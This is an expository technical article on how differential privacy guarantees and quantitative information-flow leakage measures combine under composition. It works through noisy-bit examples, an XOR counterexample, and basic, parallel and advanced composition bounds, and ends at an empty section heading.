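# How differential privacy guarantees and quantitative leakage bounds add up under composition

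## From forbidding leaks to measuring them

Many computer systems answer questions about data they must keep confidential. A statistics office publishes tables drawn from individual census returns, a hospital lets researchers query its patient records, and a login page compares every guess with a stored password. A release is any output that depends on the secret data and that an observer sees. One release often reveals very little, but observers can combine several. Composition is the joint use of several releases, treated as one system, and composition theorems bound what the releases reveal together in terms of what each reveals alone.

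Two bodies of theory supply such bounds. Differential privacy, which comes from the study of statistical databases, limits how much any release reveals about one person. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much a system's output helps an attacker who wants to learn a secret. Both are looser than an older requirement that allowed no leaks.

### Noninterference

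Under that older requirement, noninterference, what an observer sees must not depend on the secret at all. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where the theory took shape, describes it using "security domains", such as two groups of users with different clearances. One domain is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees.

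For a computer program, the test compares pairs of runs. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, divide a program's variables into "high" (confidential) and "low" (public). The program is secure if, for any two runs that start with the same low values, an attacker who watches the low values cannot tell the runs apart. A program that copies a high variable *h* into a low variable *l* fails this test. So does a program that sets *l* to 0 and then, if *h* is odd, sets *l* to 1. No statement copies *h*, and when *h* is even the program does not change *l* again, yet the final 0 reveals that *h* was even. Confidentiality is therefore a property of all of a program's possible runs, so nobody can check it by watching just one.

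For randomised systems, a sound version of noninterference has to require that each output be equally likely under every value of the secret. Sabelfeld and Myers adapt an example in which a program prints either a secret four-digit PIN or a random four-digit number, depending on the flip of a weighted coin. The set of possible outputs is the same for every PIN, but the true PIN comes up more often than any other number, so an attacker who can run the program repeatedly will soon pick it out.

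Useful systems rarely meet this standard. To meet it, a password checker would have to respond identically to right and wrong passwords, which would defeat its purpose. An encryption program also fails, because the encrypted message it sends over a public network depends on the secret message. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, gives information purchase and spreadsheet computation as further examples of programs that seem secure but have to release some information.

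One way to relax noninterference is declassification, in which the designer specifies particular flows from secret to public and permits only those. Another is to measure leaks and tolerate small ones. A program that compares one guess with a secret four-digit PIN reveals the PIN with probability 1/10,000, and a designer might accept any probability below some threshold. One reason to measure leaks is that noninterference does not distinguish this program from one that prints the PIN on the screen, since both violate it. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) criticizes non-quantitative approaches in general for treating systems as equivalent even when they protect their secrets to very different degrees.

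### Channels and one-try guesses

Quantitative information flow models a system as a channel, a table giving the probability of each output for each value of the secret. Each row corresponds to one secret value and sums to 1. The table omits the system's internal workings, on the assumption that the attacker knows the table and sees only the output.

A noisy bit will be the recurring example from here on. Someone holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and reports it truthfully with probability 0.9 and falsely with probability 0.1. Survey researchers use the same method, called randomised response, to ask embarrassing yes-or-no questions.

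| Secret | Report 0 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Noninterference would require the two rows to be identical. They are far from identical, and the size of the leak depends on what the attacker is trying to do. The simplest assumption is that the attacker gets one guess at the secret. Vulnerability is the probability that this guess is correct. Before seeing any output, the attacker's best choice is the likeliest secret, so if π[x] is the prior probability of secret x, the prior vulnerability is

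V(π) = maxₓ π[x].

After seeing output y, the attacker picks the secret that best explains it. Write C[x, y] for the table entry in row x and column y. The chance of being right, averaged over the outputs, is the posterior vulnerability

V(π, C) = Σ_y maxₓ π[x] C[x, y].

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the channel raises vulnerability, log₂ (V(π, C) / V(π)), in bits. One bit of leakage means the attacker's chance has doubled. If the noisy bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the prior vulnerability is 0.5. Each of the two possible reports contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the posterior vulnerability, which totals 0.9. The leakage is therefore log₂ 1.8, or about 0.848 bits.

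The figure depends on the prior. Suppose the attacker already believes with 95 percent confidence that the bit is 0. A report of 0 strengthens that belief. A report of 1 raises the probability of a 1 sharply, from 5 percent to about 32 percent, but 0 is still the better guess. The attacker therefore guesses 0 whatever the report and succeeds 95 percent of the time, as before, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

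Designers seldom know what an attacker believes, so they want the worst case. Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage of a channel over all prior distributions of the secret. It sounds hard to compute and is in fact very easy. Braun and colleagues prove in a few lines that it equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, the largest entry in each column of the table. In the formula for posterior vulnerability, each π[x] is at most the largest prior probability, V(π). Replacing every π[x] by V(π) can only increase the total, so

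V(π, C) ≤ V(π) × Σ_y maxₓ C[x, y].

Dividing by V(π) shows that, for any prior, vulnerability grows by at most a factor equal to the sum of the column maxima. If all secrets are equally likely, every π[x] equals V(π), so replacing π[x] with V(π) changes nothing and the bound holds with equality. For the noisy bit, the column maxima are both 0.9, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.848 bits.

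When the secret determines the output, the column for each possible output has a maximum of 1, so the min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The PIN checker has two outputs, yes and no, so its min-capacity is 1 bit. A direct count agrees with this. An attacker starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random PIN. After one check, the attacker either knows the PIN or can guess among the remaining 9,999, so the overall chance doubles to 2 in 10,000. A program that prints the PIN has 10,000 outputs and a min-capacity of about 13.3 bits.

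Earlier work measured leaks by mutual information, the average reduction in Shannon uncertainty about one variable from seeing another. (Shannon uncertainty, or entropy, is the average of log₂ (1/p) over the possible values, where p is each value's probability.) Geoffrey Smith, who proposed the min-entropy measure, used two programs to show why an average can mislead. *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of lecture slides by Gaboardi and Stoughton, also works through the example. The secret is a random 64-bit number. A "jackpot" program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. A "masking" program always prints only the last 9 bits. By mutual information, the masking program leaks slightly more, 9 bits compared with about 8.2 for the jackpot program. But the jackpot program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the masking program always leaves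 55 bits to guess. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the jackpot program and 9 for the masking program, which better reflects the risk if the secret is a cryptographic key.

A single guess at the exact secret represents only some attacks. Researchers have extended the model with gain functions, which assign a payoff to each pair of guess and secret, to cover attackers who get several tries or profit from a partly correct answer. If we measure leakage as the factor by which the expected payoff grows, it still cannot exceed the min-capacity for any prior or any gain function with payoffs between 0 and 1. Mestel (2019) recounts this result, known as the "miracle" theorem, in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*.

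### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

Differential privacy starts from a different worry. A hospital that publishes statistics wants readers to learn about its patients in general, so it cannot treat the whole dataset as a secret to protect from guessing. It wants to limit what the statistics show about any single patient. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. In symbols, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

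Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Because D and D′ can swap places, the condition limits decreases as well as increases. For a small ε such as 0.1, one person's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. At ε = 0 the probabilities must be equal, so the condition reduces to noninterference.

The logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets is the privacy loss of that output. A procedure is ε-differentially private exactly when no output has a privacy loss above ε. The noisy bit fits the definition if one regards the secret as a dataset with a single person in it, so that "0" and "1" are neighbours. A report of 0 has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The ratio is 9, a report of 1 gives the same ratio the other way round, and so ε = ln 9, about 2.20. (Differential privacy conventionally uses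 natural logarithms, so its figures are not in bits.)

The ratio is the factor by which an observer's odds can change. The attacker who gave the bit a 5 percent chance of being 1 started with odds of 1 to 19. A report of 1 multiplies those odds by 9, giving 9 to 19, or the 32 percent probability found earlier. Min-entropy leakage was zero in that case because the best guess stayed the same, whereas the privacy loss is 2.20 whatever the attacker believed beforehand.

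For a secret of one bit, a value of ε also caps the min-capacity. No entry in one row of the table can be more than e^ε times the matching entry in the other, and the extreme case gives a ceiling of log₂ (2e^ε / (1 + e^ε)). With e^ε = 9 this is log₂ 1.8 again, so the noisy bit leaks as much as its ε allows. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) reviews an upper bound of this sort for differentially private channels with one-bit inputs and outputs. *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (2022) uses the same methods to give ε a concrete meaning where people add noise to their own data before sharing it. A rise in the attacker's chance from 50 to 90 percent is easier to picture than an ε of 2.20.

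Some useful procedures satisfy the ε condition except on rare outputs. (ε, δ)-differential privacy accommodates them with an additive allowance δ on the probability of any event:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The allowance δ has to be tiny, because the definition doesn't limit how much the rare outputs can reveal. A procedure that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

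Organisations that answer many queries usually set a privacy budget, a fixed limit on total privacy loss, and subtract each release's loss from it. A budget of 5 would allow two independent reports of the noisy bit, at 2.20 each, but not a third. This subtraction assumes that privacy losses add, which needs a proof, and the proof depends on measuring each release's loss given the releases before it.

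### Four ways of combining channels

"Using two channels together" can mean several things, and a bound that holds for one arrangement may fail for another. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) precisely defines two of these arrangements.

In composition with separate secrets, each channel receives its own input. For example, two people might each hold a bit and report it through separate noisy channels. The combined secret is the pair (x₁, x₂), the combined output is the pair (y₁, y₂), and each entry of the combined table is the product C₁[x₁, y₁] × C₂[x₂, y₂]. The secrets may be correlated, as they would be if the two people were siblings and the bit recorded a genetic trait.

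In composition with one shared secret, both channels receive the same input, as when one person reports the same bit twice with fresh noise each time. The entries are again products, C₁[x, y₁] × C₂[x, y₂]. If the bit is 0, for example, the reports "0, then 1" have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Kawamoto and colleagues illustrate the difference between separate and shared secrets with Crowds, an anonymous communication protocol in which the secret is the sender's identity. Repeated runs have separate secrets when different users send the messages. If a broken route forces one user to send again, the runs share a secret, and an eavesdropper accumulates evidence about the same person.

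A cascade connects two channels so that the second receives only the output of the first. Suppose a clerk receives the noisy report and passes it on, with another 10 percent chance of flipping it. The final report is correct if neither step flips the bit or if both do, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. For an observer who sees only the clerk's version, the min-capacity is log₂ 1.64, or about 0.71 bits, compared with 0.848 bits for the first channel alone.

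The remaining arrangement is adaptive choice, where the observer picks each question after seeing the earlier answers, which can greatly increase the leak. Suppose an attacker may ask fourteen questions of the form "is the PIN at least m?" An attacker who must fix all fourteen values of m in advance divides the range of PINs into fifteen intervals, so only fifteen patterns of answers are possible and the min-capacity is log₂ 15, about 3.9 bits. An attacker who chooses each m after seeing the last answer can halve the range every time and find any of the 10,000 PINs, a leak of 13.3 bits. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues also found that adaptivity increases information flow in a model of secrets that change over time.

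Mestel brings adaptive attackers into the theory by treating the attacker's whole strategy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of answers, as a second input to the channel. The min-capacity is the largest leakage that any single strategy achieves. For deterministic systems with finitely many states, Mestel proves that the leakage grows either linearly or only logarithmically as the interaction goes on, and that a fast algorithm can determine which. Mestel calls linear growth "dangerous" and logarithmic growth "safe".

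Research on differential privacy further distinguishes adaptive from fully adaptive composition. In adaptive composition, each query may depend on earlier answers, but its privacy parameters are fixed in advance. In fully adaptive composition, the privacy parameters and the number of queries may also depend on earlier answers. For example, an analyst who sees a promising result may decide to accept a weaker privacy guarantee to get a more accurate one.

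Computing the leakage directly from the combined table is impractical because the table grows too fast. Twenty people with one noisy bit each produce about a million possible secrets and a million possible outputs, so the table has about a trillion entries. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore look for bounds on the leakage of the whole in terms of the leakages of the parts, which are easy to compute.

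### Two empty releases that reveal a secret

Such bounds need a condition on how the parts relate. Let s be a secret bit. The system tosses a fair coin and publishes the result as y₁. It also publishes y₂ = s XOR y₁, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. The release y₁ is independent of s. Seen alone, y₂ is also a fair coin toss, because y₁ flips s half the time. Each release on its own has the following table.

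| Secret | Output 0 | Output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rows are identical, so each release satisfies noninterference. Yet anyone who holds both can compute y₁ XOR y₂, which is s. The joint table has nothing in common with the separate ones:

| Secret | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

So two systems that each satisfy noninterference can violate it together. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a similar failure in ordinary software. One thread overwrites a confidential variable *h* with a constant and then copies *h* into a public variable, which is harmless when the thread runs alone. Another thread copies a different secret into *h*, which is also harmless alone because *h* is confidential. If the second thread runs between the first thread's two steps, the first thread copies the secret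 into the public variable. The type-checking rules in their survey would prevent this by rejecting any statement that copies a confidential variable into a public one, but they would also reject the first thread when it runs alone and leaks nothing.

Replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded measure does not solve the problem. For y₁ alone, the column maxima are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1 = 0. The same holds for y₂. Adding the two separately measured leakages therefore gives zero, but the column maxima of the joint table sum to 2, so the true min-capacity is 1 bit, which is the whole secret. Mutual information is also zero for each release and one bit for the pair. Under differential privacy, ε is 0 for each release, but no finite ε exists for the pair because some outputs have probability 0.5 under one secret and 0 under the other.

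The example breaks the product rule in Kawamoto and colleagues' definitions. They assume that the channels are independent, meaning that once the secret is fixed, the outcome of one does not influence the outcome of the other. Independent releases can still look correlated to an outsider, as two noisy reports of the same bit do, because both depend on the secret. Under the product rule, every entry in the joint table would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the pair would reveal nothing. Here both releases use the same coin toss, so an observer who sees both y₁ and y₂ learns the full bit.

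## Why privacy losses add across releases

Unlike the exclusive-or pair, releases that use separate randomness follow the product rule, so their privacy losses add. For example, two reports of the noisy bit, each with fresh noise, are both 0 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the bit is 0, and with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 81, or 9 × 9, so the privacy loss is ln 81, about 4.39, which is twice the loss of ln 9 from a single report.

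Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves the general theorem the same way. Let M₁, …, M_k be procedures with independent randomness, where Mᵢ satisfies εᵢ-differential privacy, and let M publish all their outputs. For neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any outputs y₁, …, y_k,

Pr[M(D) = (y₁, …, y_k)] / Pr[M(D′) = (y₁, …, y_k)] = ∏ᵢ Pr[Mᵢ(D) = yᵢ] / Pr[Mᵢ(D′) = yᵢ].

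The i-th factor on the right is at most e^εᵢ, so the product is at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k). This bound holds for every combination of outputs, and summing it over combinations extends it to every set of them. The joint release therefore satisfies (ε₁ + … + ε_k)-differential privacy, or kε-differential privacy if every εᵢ equals ε. This result is called basic composition.

The sum is an upper limit, and many outputs fall well below it. The reports "0, then 1" have probability 0.09 whichever value the bit has, so their losses cancel. But no smaller limit is correct in general, as Steinke shows with counts protected by Laplace noise. Laplace noise is a random error whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from zero. If one person can change a count by at most 1, adding this noise makes the count ε-differentially private. Suppose one person's presence raises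 all k counts by 1. If every noisy answer is above the true count with that person included, each answer contributes the maximum factor of e^ε, and the probability ratio is exactly e^(kε). This requires all k errors to be positive, which for 20 counts happens about once in a million runs. Pure ε-differential privacy must bound the loss even in this case, while accepting a small extra δ allows bounds that grow roughly with the square root of k.

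### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Smith's lecture notes *Differential Privacy II* (2023) describe an analyst who first gets noisy counts of the people with diabetes and the people with high blood pressure in a dataset. If both counts are at least 100, the analyst asks how many people have both conditions, and otherwise asks about heart disease. The answers are not independent, because the first two counts determine the next question.

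The proof still works. Write M₂(D; a₁) for the procedure that runs after the first answer a₁. Then

Pr[M(D) = (a₁, a₂)] = Pr[M₁(D) = a₁] × Pr[M₂(D; a₁) = a₂].

Dividing by the same expression for D′ again gives one ratio per release. The same a₁ appears in the numerator and denominator, so the second ratio compares the probabilities of the same answer to one fixed question on two neighbouring datasets. This ratio is at most e^ε₂ if M₂ satisfies ε₂-differential privacy for every possible a₁. With more releases, each one has to meet its bound for every possible history of earlier answers, so the analyst's reasons for choosing a question don't matter.

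Smith uses this to build a private version of a standard clustering algorithm, which repeatedly assigns data points to the nearest of several centres and then recomputes the centres. Each round needs a noisy count and a noisy sum for every cluster. One demonstration has 2,000 points, three clusters, six rounds and a total ε of 0.5, so each of the twelve noisy steps gets about 0.042. The total is still 0.5 even though noise in early rounds affects which points belong to which cluster later, which makes the later queries impossible to predict. In the run that Smith plots, the private centres end up in essentially the same places as the non-private ones.

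A bound that holds only on average over histories or datasets is not enough for privacy losses to add. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives an example in which each person in a dataset has one random bit. One procedure takes a guess at the whole list of bits and returns the true list if the guess is noticeably better than chance, and nothing otherwise. With 10,000 people and a threshold of 5,250 correct bits, a blind guess succeeds about once in 3.5 million tries, so the procedure seems very safe on average. Another procedure publishes a noisy copy of the list in which each bit is correct with probability 0.55, which satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 0.2. The noisy copy has about 5,500 correct bits, so an analyst who submits it as the guess almost always receives the whole dataset. The average-case argument assumed that the bits looked random to the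 analyst, which is no longer true after the noisy copy is published. The guess-checking procedure is not differentially private, because its privacy loss has no limit for some guesses.

### What the exclusive-or pair really costs

The per-history condition also deals with the exclusive-or pair. The coin toss y₁ has the same distribution whatever the secret s is, so it costs 0. The second release, y₂ = s XOR y₁, has to satisfy its bound given y₁. If y₁ is 0, then y₂ equals s, and the table for the second release is this:

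| Secret | y₂ = 0 | y₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

No finite ε covers this table, and the same is true if y₁ is 1, because the columns just swap. If we measure the privacy loss of each release given the earlier ones, the loss is therefore 0 for y₁ and infinite for y₂, so any finite privacy budget rules out the second release before it happens. If y₂ is published first, the infinite loss moves to y₁. The earlier total of zero came from a table for y₂ that averages over both results of the coin toss, although the observer already knows the result.

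More ordinary systems can make this mistake by reusing noise. Steinke and Ullman describe an employer who asks a health insurer how many employees have a certain condition. The answer is 416 the day before a new employee starts and 417 the day after, which reveals that the new employee has the condition. Fresh noise hides the difference: the insurer might answer 420 and then 415. But suppose the insurer draws a single error, +4, and adds it both times. The answers are 420 and 421, each is properly private by itself, and subtracting one from the other removes the noise. Given the first answer, the second has no randomness left. (Repeating the same *answer* to the same question about the same data is harmless, since the second copy tells the employer nothing new.)

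The proof also covers perfect secrecy, where every εᵢ is 0. Each release then has the same distribution on neighbouring datasets for every history, so each factor in the product is 1, and so is the product. Noninterference therefore composes as long as each component satisfies it given everything the observer has already seen. The exclusive-or releases satisfy it only when judged separately. The reused noise shows that judging releases separately is just as unsafe when ε is positive, so the failure does not come from requiring zero leakage.

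### Adding the allowances for rare failures

For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, both parameters add across releases. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) states the standard result that k adaptive releases, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. The parameters also add when they differ between releases. Ten releases with ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million have a total ε of 1 and a total δ of one in 100,000.

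The proof has to work with sets of outputs, because checking single outputs isn't enough when δ is positive, as explained in course slides from OpenDP, an open-source software project for differential privacy. Suppose a procedure publishes the entire dataset together with a random 30-bit number. Every single output has a probability below one in a billion, so the procedure would pass an output-by-output test with δ = one in a billion, even though it hides nothing.

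For two releases, take any set S of output pairs. Given a first answer a, let q(a) be the probability that the second answer completes a pair in S when the dataset is D′, and let f(a) be the smaller of 1 and e^ε₂ × q(a). By the second release's guarantee, the corresponding probability under D is at most f(a) + δ₂. Averaging over the first answer gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (average of f under D) + δ₂.

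Since f lies between 0 and 1, the first release's guarantee applies to its average just as it does to a probability:

average of f under D ≤ e^ε₁ × (average of f under D′) + δ₁.

The average of f under D′ is at most e^ε₂ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], so

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ₁ + δ₂.

Here too the second guarantee has to hold for every a. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) gives an artificial example of what happens otherwise. A system first publishes a random number r between 1 and, say, a million. If the next query is r, it publishes the entire dataset. A query fixed in advance matches r with probability one in a million, so the system is private with ε = 0 and a tiny δ against analysts who have to choose their query that way. But an analyst who sees r first can submit it as the query and get the dataset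 every time.

An analyst may switch between several systems that each keep a hidden internal state between queries. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, prove that the ε values still add under pure differential privacy, provided that the systems use independent randomness and each is private against adaptive analysts. Their bound for δ was up to e^(total ε) times the plain sum. Henzinger and colleagues credit later work by Lyu with extending the ordinary composition theorems to (ε, δ)-differential privacy in this concurrent setting.

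### Computing on a release, and protecting groups

Computing something from a release without going back to the data adds no privacy loss. This property is called post-processing. If a function g turns output y into g(y), the event "g(y) = b" is the event that y belongs to a certain set, and the guarantee for the original release already covers every set. The same holds for a randomised g if its randomness is independent of the release, because the argument applies for each value of g's random choices. In the cascade with the clerk, the final report is correct with probability 0.82, so its ε is ln(0.82/0.18), about 1.52, compared with 2.20 for the report that the clerk received. In the exclusive-or pair, y₂ is not post-processing of y₁, because computing y₂ requires s.

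The guarantee for one person extends to groups, but it weakens as the group grows. A dataset can be changed into one that differs in m people's data in m steps, one person at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so m steps multiply it by at most e^(mε). At ε = 0.1, a family of four has a guarantee of 0.4, which is a factor of about 1.5. For 100 people the factor is about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

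A release can be useful only if the guarantee weakens as more records change. Smith points out that if ε is much smaller than 1/n for a dataset of n people, the output can hardly depend on the data. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.0001, replacing every record gives a privacy loss of at most 0.1, so even completely different datasets produce nearly the same output distribution, and at ε = 0 the distributions are identical.

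Group privacy is weaker when δ is positive. Vadhan and Wang give the allowance for m people as δ × (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 0.1 this is about 16δ for ten people and about 209,000δ for a hundred, so a δ of one in a million becomes about 0.21 for a hundred people. The OpenDP slides therefore limit group privacy to groups of up to roughly 1/ε people.

### Releases about different people

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, consider two hospitals with overlapping populations that each independently publish ε-private statistics. Someone who is a patient at both has a guarantee of 2ε, even if the hospitals don't coordinate. If nobody attends both, each person's data affect only one release. Adding someone to the combined dataset then changes one factor in the product and leaves the others at 1, so the total privacy loss is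 the largest of the εᵢ, not their sum. Because of this rule, often called parallel composition, a table of counts by age group can have fifty rows with the same total privacy loss as a single row.

The rule requires that the subsets don't overlap and that each person's subset depends only on that person's record. Splitting patients at their exact median age would violate the second condition, because adding one patient could shift the median and move someone else into the other subset.

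The result also depends on what "differ in one person's data" means. The argument above adds or removes a person. Under the other common definition, neighbouring datasets have the same size and one record takes a different value. A person can then leave one subset and enter another, which changes two releases. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the rule fails in that case. Each procedure publishes the exact number of records it receives. Replacing a record never changes that number, so each procedure has ε = 0. But when each procedure runs on a different subset, moving one record between subsets always changes two of the published numbers, so no finite ε covers all the releases together. If each release instead meets its bound as a procedure on the full dataset, the paper proves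 that the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the two largest εᵢ. A guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record also implies 2ε for replacing one, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition (*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy*, 2023).

Public facts that link the subsets can also break the maximum rule. If everyone knows the exact total number of patients, a person can join one subset only if someone leaves that subset or another. *Blowfish Privacy* (2013), which adapts differential privacy to data with publicly known constraints, proves that the maximum rule holds if each constraint affects only one subset. For data that change over time, Henzinger and colleagues prove that the rule still holds for pure ε when an adversary chooses the updates based on earlier answers, but they construct a counterexample for (ε, δ) with an unlimited number of procedures.

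When releases use subsets of the data that overlap only a little, the total privacy loss falls between that of disjoint subsets and that of releases that all use the same data. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give the example of hospitals that each publish a noisy count of available ambulances. If each count is ε-differentially private and no ambulance serves more than three hospitals, the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, however many hospitals there are.

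### Five queries on one dataset

Suppose a hospital answers five counting queries with independent Laplace noise. The third is Smith's follow-up question. Its subject depends on the first two answers, but its ε is 0.3 whatever those answers are. The last two queries cover separate age groups, divided at a fixed age of 50. Adding or removing one patient gives a neighbouring dataset.

| Query | ε | Cost to a patient under 50 | Cost to a patient aged 50 or over |
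|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Patients with high blood pressure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follow-up question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Smokers under 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Smokers aged 50 or over | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first three queries have a combined privacy loss bound of 0.7. The two smoking queries add only the larger of their bounds, 0.3 and 0.5, so the bound for the whole dataset is 1.2. One patient's presence can therefore multiply the probability of any set of five answers by at most e^1.2, about 3.3. Adding all five bounds would have given 1.5, a factor of about 4.5. For a family of three, the privacy loss bound is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6.

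An analyst who wants the total number of smokers can add the last two answers with no further privacy loss, while asking the hospital for a fresh count would add to the loss. If the hospital has to protect the contents of a record, including the patient's age, rather than the patient's presence, the losses from the two smoking counts add up to 0.8, because changing a smoker's age from 49 to 50 alters both counts. The total then goes back up to 1.5.

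## Why the total can grow more slowly than the sum

The sum kε is the total privacy loss for the worst combination of outputs, which almost never occurs when there are many releases. Suppose a bit is reported 100 times, with fresh noise and ε = 0.1 each time. Each report is true with probability e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.525. If the bit is 0, a report of 0 has a privacy loss of +0.1, and a report of 1 has a loss of −0.1 because it is evidence for the wrong value. The total reaches kε = 10 only if all 100 reports are true, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^28. On average, 52.5 reports are true and 47.5 are false, for a total loss of 0.5.

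### Privacy loss as a random variable

Steinke therefore treats the privacy loss as a random variable Z, whose value depends on the output the procedure produces on dataset D. Pure ε-differential privacy requires that Z never exceed ε, but (ε, δ)-differential privacy holds if Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This is because any set of outputs can be split into those with a loss of at most ε and the rest. The first part is at most e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and the rest adds at most δ to the set's probability under D.

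If the releases use independent randomness, the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, so its mean is the sum of their means. For the noisy bit, the mean loss is ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is close to ε²/2 when ε is small and about 0.005 at ε = 0.1.

No procedure can have a mean loss equal to ε, unless ε is 0. Every output would have to be exactly e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and then the probabilities under D would add up to e^ε instead of 1. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved in 2010 that the mean is at most ε(e^ε − 1). A short argument gives the same bound. Write P(y) and Q(y) for the probabilities of output y under D and D′. The mean loss with D and D′ swapped is never negative, so adding it to the original mean can only increase the result. The two means add up to

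Σ_y (P(y) − Q(y)) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

Each logarithm is at most ε in absolute value. Each difference is at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller of P(y) and Q(y), and these smaller values sum to at most 1, so the whole expression is at most ε(e^ε − 1). Steinke lowers the bound on the mean to ε²/2.

The losses also fluctuate around their mean, but independent fluctuations partly cancel. Each loss has a standard deviation of at most ε, so the total of k losses has a standard deviation of at most ε√k. For the 100 noisy bits, the total has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the worst case of 10 is about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean.

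### The advanced composition bound

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a total can stray. If k independent variables each lie in an interval of width w, their sum exceeds its mean by β or more with probability at most exp(−2β²/(kw²)). Privacy losses lie between −ε and ε, so w is 2ε. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for β gives β = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)). Adding the bound on the mean gives the advanced composition theorem: k releases that are each ε-differentially private are together (ε′, δ)-differentially private, with

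ε′ = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

If each release also has its own allowance δ₀, the total allowance is kδ₀ + δ.

The losses from adaptive queries are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not cover them. Dwork and colleagues use Azuma's inequality instead, and *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) shows the step in full. The proof subtracts from each loss its mean given all earlier answers. The remainder has mean zero whatever those answers were, so the running total of the remainders has no tendency to rise or fall. Azuma's inequality gives such a total the same bound that Hoeffding's gives a sum of independent terms. Each release is ε-differentially private whatever the earlier answers were, so the bound on the mean also holds for every history.

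For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the mean term is 10 × 0.105 = 1.05 and the fluctuation term is 5.26, so the total is 6.31, compared with 10 for the plain sum. Kairouz and colleagues replace the mean term with the noisy bit's mean, kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.50 here and lowers the total to 5.76.

For a small number of releases, the formula gives a larger bound than the plain sum. With ten releases at the same settings, the sum is 1.0 and the advanced bound is 1.77. The fluctuation term grows only with √k, but it starts out large because the total loss may exceed the bound with a probability of at most one in a million. At ε = 0.1, the advanced bound becomes smaller than the sum at 35 releases, or at 31 with the sharper mean term. Both bounds are valid, so a privacy accountant can always use the smaller one.

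With unequal parameters, Steinke's version of the bound is ½Σεᵢ² + √(2 ln(1/δ) Σεᵢ²). For the hospital's five queries, a patient aged 50 or over had losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The formula gives 3.6, which is three times their sum of 1.2.

Large values of ε also weaken the advantage. Once ε reaches ln 2, about 0.69, the mean term kε(e^ε − 1) is at least kε, so the 2010 formula can never improve on the sum. The sharper formula can, but for the original noisy bit, with ε = 2.20, it takes 691 reports to do so. Even for small ε, the total eventually grows roughly in proportion to k, because the mean term does. At ε = 0.1, the two terms of the sharper formula are about equal at 11,000 releases, where the total is already above 100.

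### The exact optimum

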